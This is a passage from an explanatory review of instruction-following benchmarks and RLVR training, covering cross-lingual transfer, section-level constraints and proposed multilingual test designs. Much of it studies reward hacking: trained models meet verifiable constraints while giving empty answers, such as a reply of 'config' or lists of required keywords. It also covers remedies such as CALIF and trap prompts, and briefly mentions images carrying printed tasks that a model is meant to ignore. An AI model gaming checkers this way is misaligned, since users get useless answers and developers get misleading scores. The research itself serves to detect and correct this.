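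Transfer to other languages was stronger. On the first turn of Multi-IF, the same model rose from 67.3% to 79.4%, although the RLVR data was all in English. English prompts alone can't account for this gain, because even if they made up a quarter of the test and improved by 16 points, the other languages would have needed to improve by nearly 11 points on average. The gain was 13.7 points by the third turn, so the benefit lasted through longer conversations. Peng and colleagues don't give scores for each language, so scores in some languages could have fallen.

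### Constraints on part of a response

In all the tests above, most constraints apply to the whole response. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tests constraints that apply to one section of a document. A prompt gives a topic and an outline, then lists separate requirements for each section. In one example, the section on the history of the ice hockey world championships must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. Programs check some constraints, and a judge model checks the others, including those on what each section has to cover.

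LIFT-Bench has 784 tasks. Some have outlines and some are "flat", meaning every constraint applies to the whole response. The score is a weighted share of constraints met, so it is closer to instruction-level than to prompt-level accuracy.

| Model | Tasks with outlines | Flat tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 71% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 72% |
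| GPT-5 nano | 59% | 71% |

GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5 nano by 37 points on tasks with outlines, but the two are level on flat tasks. Flat tests therefore only partly measure a model's ability to apply a constraint to the right section. Small differences here are uncertain because the judge agreed only moderately with people (F1 of 0.73, where 1 is perfect).

LIFT also tests how far training generalizes. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with RLVR on either IFTrain or LIFT-Train, a training set made the same way as LIFT-Bench. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are external benchmarks with human-written instructions.

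| Test | Before | Change with IFTrain | Change with LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | +5.2 points | +1.1 points |
| IFBench | 27.0% | +16.0 points | +0.8 points |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | +2.8 points | +39.9 points |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | −1.8 points | +0.9 points |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | −0.8 points | +0.3 points |

Each training set helped most on the benchmark made by the same team. Training on IFTrain raised scores on IFBench by 16 points, but it barely raised them on LIFT-Bench and slightly lowered them on the outside tests, so the IFBench gain may not reflect generalisation to new constraint types. LIFT-Train generalised no better. Its gains on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which the paper presents as improvements, are too small to distinguish from no change. The paper's stronger claim is that LIFT-Train avoids the very short, poor responses that training on IFTrain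 produced.

Transfer was better when the constraint types stayed the same and only their scope changed. Training Qwen3 32B on tasks with outlines raised its score on flat tasks from 60.4% to 80.5%. This increase was about two thirds of the gain from training on both kinds. Training on flat tasks gave about half of the possible gain on tasks with outlines.

### A two-by-two test of constraint types and languages

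A translated IFEval varies the language and IFBench varies the constraint types. Testing general compliance in a multilingual model requires varying both:

1. **Split the constraint types.** Choose types that work in every language being tested, and hold out whole families. If training includes "at most N words", a test of "between M and N words" is hardly new.
2. **Split the languages.** Train in English and Spanish, for example, and hold out Finnish and Hindi. Mix common and less common languages in both groups.
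3. **Test all four combinations before and after training.** Use the same new requests in each, with checkers that native speakers have audited. Gains matter more than final scores, because the held-out types may be harder.
4. **Swap the types and repeat.** Train a second copy on the held-out types and test it on the others. A pattern that appears in both runs is unlikely to come from one unusually hard set of constraints.

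The test needs more prompts than most benchmarks have. Xu and colleagues calculate that with 300 prompts, a score near 45% has a margin of error of about 5.6 points. If 60 of the 300 prompts change from fail to pass and 15 change from pass to fail, the gain is 15 points with a margin of 5.4. The difference between that gain and a similar one in another cell has a margin of 7.6 points, and reducing it to 4 would take about 1,100 prompts per cell. Each cell also needs a good number of constraint types, since more prompts can't make up for testing only three or four.

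These invented gains, in points, show five patterns that the test could find:

| Pattern | Seen types, seen languages | Seen types, unseen languages | Unseen types, seen languages | Unseen types, unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +16 | +14 | +13 | +12 |
| B | +16 | +14 | +2 | +1 |
| C | +16 | +3 | +13 | +2 |
| D | +16 | +3 | +2 | 0 |
| E | +16 | +14 | +13 | −6 |

Pattern A is what we would expect from a model that follows constraints in general. In pattern B, the model has learned particular constraint types and can apply them in any language. A developer who tested only on IFEval and its translations would see only the first two columns of gains, which are the same in both patterns.

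Pattern C suggests that the model has learned to follow constraints in general, but only in the training languages, so adding languages to the training data should help more than adding constraint types. In pattern D, the model has learned little beyond its training examples. In pattern E, performance drops only where both the constraint type and the language are new. The tester should read those responses first, because the model may have switched to answering in English.

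No published study of instruction following appears to report results for all four cells. VerIF comes closest. Tülu 3 gained 16 points on English IFEval, 12 on Multi-IF and about 3 on IFBench. This resembles pattern B, but nobody has tested Tülu 3 on new constraint types in other languages.

Dobler and colleagues report a complete set of results for logic puzzles and mathematics. In French, a new kind of puzzle reduced the gain far more than training in English instead of French did. In Swahili, the training language mattered much more.

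Existing work only partly covers untrained constraints in languages other than English. M-IFEval has new constraint types for French, Japanese and Spanish, and Xiao and colleagues wrote rules specific to Chinese. But when a constraint type exists in only one language, we can't tell whether a low gain comes from the type or the language. Translating part of IFBench would work better. Some of its constraints, such as ending sentences with emoji, writing two statements for every question and printing multiples of 7, make sense in almost any language, but others, such as title case and alphabetical word order, do not.

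## Checking that the response still answers the request

A model could follow new kinds of constraint in every language and still give useless answers, because most checkers never test whether a response answers the request. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, give an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. When they asked the model for an explanation, it wrote a full one, which three judge models scored 9.33 out of 10 on average. When they also required exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checker passed this response, but the judges gave it 2.00. The model could easily have included five numbers in a full explanation.

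### Quality with and without the constraint

Yoon and colleagues ran frontier models on IFBench, the English test of 58 less familiar constraint types. They used programs to score constraint satisfaction (loose prompt-level accuracy), and had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade response quality, or how well each response answered the request, from 1 to 10. Models with higher constraint satisfaction tended to have lower response quality.

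The most compliant models might have been worse at the tasks themselves, so the team also gave models the requests without constraints. All the models in this comparison answered those requests well. Adding the constraints lowered their grades, and the largest drops were among the models that satisfied the constraints most often.

This suggests another reason IFBench scores vary so much between developers. Some models may score higher partly because they answer the request less fully in order to meet the constraint. A leaderboard that publishes only constraint satisfaction can't show whether this happens.

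### What RLVR does to response quality

Comparing models from different developers can't show that training caused the problem. OLMo 3, a family of open models, provides better evidence because its developers released versions from before and after RLVR. In all three pairs, Yoon and colleagues found higher constraint satisfaction and lower response quality after RLVR. This fits reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without producing the behaviour the reward was meant to encourage. However, the RLVR stage also covered other tasks, so the reward for following constraints may not be the only cause.

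The team therefore trained models only on prompts with constraints. They used Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, each with and without written-out reasoning, and the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B. The training set had 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each, and the reward was the share of constraints met. Across the five configurations, RLVR raised average constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 26.98 to 44.93. Response quality fell in every configuration, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

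Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points after training even on prompts that the model had already passed, where compliance could not improve. It fell by 2.05 points on prompts that the model failed before training and passed afterwards, but some loss is to be expected when a model starts to obey a difficult constraint. In one prompt that the model had already passed, the user asked what a Python function does and limited each word to five uses. The original model gave a good explanation within the limit, but after RLVR the model's whole response was "config".

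The damage was worst for constraints on word choice, where constraint satisfaction also improved most. Responses to prompts with these constraints became much shorter.

Two other teams found similar behaviour without using a judge's grades. When Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on IFTrain, the reward reached its maximum by step 180. By then, the median response on held-out prompts had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5, and by step 390 to 18. Some of the highly rewarded responses contained only the required keywords.

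In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) wrote trap prompts that each invite a particular shortcut. One asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets and shows the word "title" in brackets as an example. A program then checks whether the response copies the example instead of inventing a title. Other traps catch dummy list entries, copied section markers and meaningless repetition. When the team trained Qwen2.5 7B with programs as the only source of reward, its shortcut rate on the trap prompts reached 65.7%. One model trained without safeguards scored 90.0% on IFEval but still had a high shortcut rate.

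### Adding a reward model

Pyatkin and colleagues had already seen this problem when they introduced IFBench. They removed the constraints from the prompts and asked GPT-4.1 to grade how well each response answered what was left. On both IFEval and IFBench, GPT-4.1 graded the model higher before RLVR than after. In an extreme case, the user asked how far a shop should cut the price of its flowers to maximise profit. The constraints required at least 972 words and several keywords, and the response repeated five required words in bold over and over.

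Their remedy adds a reward model, which scores responses according to human-style preferences. If $V$ is the reward from the checkers and $S$ is the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is about the reward model's average score. A response that meets no constraints gets no bonus, however good it is.

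| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| RLVR with checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| RLVR with checkers and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training with checkers alone lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2's ordinary requests by 12.2 points. Adding the reward model recovered 10.3 of those points but removed most of the improvement in following constraints. The model kept 5.0 of the 11.1 points gained on IFEval and 4.5 of the 19.1 gained on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the result as "slightly lower on instruction following", which understates the loss on IFBench. The figures with the reward model are from step 1,100, so longer training might have raised them.

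Guo, Liang and colleagues tried a stricter version, in which the reward is zero if a judge decides that the response doesn't fulfil the purpose of the request. They report that this check cut the rate of shortcuts from 14.53% to 7.60%. Qwen2.5 7B trained this way still improved from 72.6% to 83.7% on IFEval, so penalising empty answers doesn't have to cancel the gains on familiar constraint types.

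### How CALIF works

Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy called CALIF that needs no judge or reward model during training. It starts from Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and a response $y$,

$$p(y\mid x,c)\propto p(c\mid y,x)\;p(y\mid x)$$

The first factor is the probability that the response meets the constraints, which the checkers measure. The second is how probable the response would be if the user had made the request without the constraints. Ordinary RLVR leaves the second factor out of the reward.

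To estimate it, CALIF uses a frozen copy of the model from before RLVR, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The copy gives a probability to each token of the response when the prompt contains only the request, and the score is the average logarithm:

$$\ell(y;x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Scores are negative, and a score nearer zero means a more probable response. In one example, a user asks for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence. The original model's explanation scores −1.25. After ordinary RLVR, Qwen3 1.7B writes one vague sentence followed by "Every sentence ends with an emoji", and this response scores −5.05.

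Simply rewarding a higher score creates a new shortcut, because repetitive text is easy to predict. CALIF therefore rewards scores within a range that it sets separately for each prompt:

1. Before training, the original model writes one response to the full prompt, with its constraints, and another to the request alone.
2. The frozen copy scores both as answers to the request alone. The score of the constrained response is the lower bound, $\ell_0$, and the score of the unconstrained one is the upper bound, $\ell_1$.
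3. During training, the copy scores each new response in the same way.
4. If $v$ is the share of constraints met, a response below the lower bound earns $v$. A response within the range earns $v+0.1$, provided that it meets at least one constraint. A response above the upper bound earns nothing.

If the bounds are in the wrong order, there is no bonus. Responses up to $\ell_1$ receive $v$ and those above it receive nothing.

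Suppose a prompt has two constraints, with bounds of −1.5 and −0.9. These invented responses would earn:

| Response | Score | Constraints met | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the required keywords | −5.0 | 2 of 2 | 1.0 |
| A proper answer | −1.2 | 2 of 2 | 1.1 |
| A proper answer | −1.2 | 1 of 2 | 0.6 |
| One phrase repeated | −0.4 | 2 of 2 | 0 |

The bonus can't outweigh a constraint, because the training prompts have at most five constraints and each is worth at least 0.2. It mainly affects responses that meet the same number of constraints. Training used GRPO, which compares the rewards of responses to the same prompt, so a difference of 0.1 can determine which ones it reinforces.

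### What CALIF gains and gives up

Across the five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64 and left response quality almost unchanged, at 4.59. That is 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction from ordinary RLVR. Results for Qwen3 1.7B show what each part of the method does:

| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average length in tokens |
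|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checkers only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checkers plus a bonus for higher likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

The model returns to very short answers without the lower bound, and its answers get longer and worse without the upper bound. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't replace these bounds. When Yoon and colleagues made the penalty strong enough to restore the original quality, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00.

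On three other English benchmarks, whose criteria cover content as well as form, CALIF beat the original models on 40 of 45 measures, while ordinary RLVR beat them on 14. The most relevant measure is ComplexBench's "utility" score, which covers usefulness and factual accuracy. Averaged over the five configurations, it was 57.7% before training, 51.4% after RLVR and 57.6% with CALIF. So CALIF seems to preserve the usefulness of answers rather than improve it.

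The team also compared CALIF with a judge-based bonus similar to Pyatkin and colleagues' remedy:

| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B, constraints | Tülu 3 8B, quality | Qwen3 4B with reasoning, constraints | Qwen3 4B with reasoning, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| The original model as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| A larger model as judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 41.00 | 5.32 |

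The larger judge gave the best quality in both cases, though it had an advantage because training and evaluation used the same grading prompt. CALIF gave the best constraint satisfaction. CALIF looks like the better choice for a developer who can't run a second model during training. Otherwise the evidence doesn't clearly favour either method.

These averages also don't show how many responses both met the constraints and answered the request. On IFBench, ordinary RLVR produces far more passes than CALIF, and some of them are good answers. Counting the responses that do both would show which method serves users better.

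### When users want the constraint to come first

One argument for strict compliance is that some constraints matter more than polish. An elegant answer in broken JSON is useless if a program has to read it. *IFMTBench*, which tests translation under constraints, scores an item zero if the translation breaks a required format or omits a required term. According to the paper, industrial users expect instructions to take priority over fluency.

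Even when a constraint takes priority, an empty answer is unacceptable, and so is valid JSON with nothing useful in its fields. Putting the constraint first is easiest to defend when it conflicts with the request, as with a recipe that may not repeat any word. Pyatkin and colleagues checked IFBench by hand to avoid prompts where a model could satisfy only the constraint or only the request. Some of its constraints almost certainly still lower quality, such as making each word start with the next letter of the alphabet.

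A better answer was often clearly possible. One user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list marked with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. After ordinary RLVR, the model listed the four names without defining them. The CALIF version used the same markers and defined all four terms. Both responses passed the checker, but the judge gave the first a 1 and the second a 6.

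A tester can separate unavoidable losses from avoidable ones by having people write compliant answers to a sample of the prompts. If their answers score 8 and the model's score 3, the constraint doesn't cause most of the loss.

### How far to trust the quality grades

Judge models gave all the quality grades here, and Yoon and colleagues report no human ratings. Three judges graded the frontier models, but only GPT-5.6 Sol graded the five trained configurations. It also compared CALIF's responses with those from ordinary RLVR, and CALIF's win rate was 78.1%, counting each tie as half a win. The RLVR responses were often much shorter, and judges tend to prefer longer answers, so CALIF's true advantage may be smaller.

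The grading prompt's criteria include depth and creativity as well as relevance and accuracy, so a short answer may lose points even when the user wanted a short one. The criteria also include how well the response conforms to the constraints, although the judge is supposed to grade only the answer to the request. A clearer criterion would be whether the response gives the user what they requested.

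These weaknesses make the size of the loss uncertain, but they can't account for all of it. Even without a judge, it is clear that "config" doesn't explain a function, and the trap prompts and shrinking responses are also evidence of a loss.

Judges can also be too lenient about content. Goldstein and colleagues compared Gemma 4 31B with people on 305 decisions about whether a document met a content requirement. People accepted 227. Gemma accepted 292 when given the full prompt and the whole document, and 266 when given only a short description of the task and the relevant passage. The shorter input raised its agreement with people (macro-F1) from 0.54 to 0.73. A judge of response quality should likewise be given the request without a long list of constraints around it.

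### Has anyone measured the loss outside English?

No published study appears to have graded the same requests with and without constraints in a language other than English, or tracked that difference through training. There is reason to expect a similar loss in other languages, because Peng and colleagues found that RLVR on English prompts improved constraint following in them. A decline in how well responses answer the request could carry over in the same way.

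The closest measurement is in *IFMTBench*, which reports constraint following and translation quality side by side for seven languages. It subtracts the constraint-following score from the quality score and calls the result an alignment tax. On prompts with one constraint, Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure is −8.64, which the paper interprets as fluency sacrificed for obedience. The subtraction can't show such a sacrifice, because the two scores measure different things on different scales. Gemini's translation quality of 83.3 is almost the same as Gemma 4 31B's 83.6, although Gemini follows constraints much better (92.0 against 84.0). Hy-MT2 A3B, a specialised translation model, has the highest quality of all at 85.6 and follows constraints as well as Gemini does. Measuring whether constraints reduce quality would require translating the same texts without them and comparing the quality scores.

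*MM-IFEval-Pro* tests models that read images, in Chinese and English. The "attack-resistant" in its title refers to images with a task printed on them, such as "classify this review", not to gaming the checkers. The user asks for the text in the image, and a model fails if it carries out the printed task instead of copying the text. Xiao and colleagues report that after RLVR, Qwen3-VL 8B's constraint score rose from 79.0% to 88.3% in Chinese and from 78.6% to 89.7% in English. Its score on the text-only IFEval rose from 83.9% to 86.7%. None of these scores measures whether open-ended answers in Chinese became better or worse.

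That test's checker for the copying task compares the response with the actual words in the image, so a model can't pass without doing what the user asked. Some of the training prompts similarly pair a format check with a check on a numerical answer. Testers could check answers this way for text requests in any language when there is a known answer, but not for a recipe or a poem.

Two other papers examine both answer quality and instruction-following outside English. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a filter for Korean and English training examples that checks the constraints and separately scores the answer's accuracy and completeness. The filter may prevent answers that meet the constraints but have little content, but it doesn't measure how often they occur. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) found correct answers that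 weren't in the requested language. Across ten languages other than English, Qwen3 4B reached a correct answer at least once in 16 attempts on 84.3% of problems, but it gave a correct answer in the requested language on only 17.9%.

CALIF is also untested as a remedy in other languages. One advantage is that it does not need a judge that knows the language, but it assumes that the original model already answers the request well. In a language where the model writes poor answers or switches to English, CALIF would take its bounds from those answers.

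### Running the check in another language

The basic experiment needs no new benchmark. XIFBench, for example, already has 93 requests in six languages, both alone and with added constraints. A tester could grade how well the responses answer the original request in each version:

1. **Choose requests that leave room for a good answer.** A native speaker should confirm that each constraint allows one. Write a few compliant answers by hand as a reference.
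2. **Run each request with and without its constraints.** Use the same settings, and collect several responses to each version.
3. **Grade only the answer to the request.** Show the judge the original request and the response, without saying which version of the prompt produced it. Ask for a grade and for a yes or no on whether the response answers the request. Score the constraints separately, with audited checkers.
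4. **Validate the judge in that language.** Native speakers should label a sample of responses to both versions. Add some deliberately empty ones that pass the checker, such as lists of keywords, because a judge that accepts these will miss the problem.
5. **Repeat the experiment after training.** Keep the prompts, judge and checkers the same.

If $Q_\ell^{\text{alone}}$ and $Q_\ell^{\text{constrained}}$ are the average grades in language $\ell$, the quality lost to the constraints is

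$$D_\ell=Q_\ell^{\text{alone}}-Q_\ell^{\text{constrained}}$$

A judge that scores every Hindi response too high by the same amount doesn't affect $D$. But if the judge distinguishes poorly between good and bad Hindi answers, $D$ will be too small and Hindi will look safer than it is.

Here are invented results for one model:

| Language and stage | Constraints met | Quality, request alone | Quality, with constraints | Quality lost | Constraints met and request answered |
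|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, before training | 60% | 8.0 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 55% |
| English, after training | 80% | 8.0 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 70% |
| Hindi, before training | 50% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.8 | 45% |
| Hindi, after training | 70% | 7.4 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 38% |

After training, constraint satisfaction rises by 20 points in both English and Hindi. The share of responses that both satisfy the constraints and answer the request rises by 15 points in English but falls by 7 in Hindi, so the training made the model less useful in Hindi. Grades for answering the request, ignoring the constraints, barely change, so an ordinary test of answer quality would not have shown the decline in Hindi.

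The margin of error for the quality lost comes from the differences between paired grades, as in a paired comparison of languages. If those differences have a standard deviation of 2.5 across 300 requests, the margin is about 0.3 points.

If no judge is reliable in a language, two simpler checks can still give a warning. The first compares the median length of responses with and without constraints, leaving out prompts that set a length. The second uses translated trap prompts and a program that detects copied placeholders, which works in any language. A sharp change in either result after training is a reason to have native speakers read the responses, though neither check shows that an answer is good.
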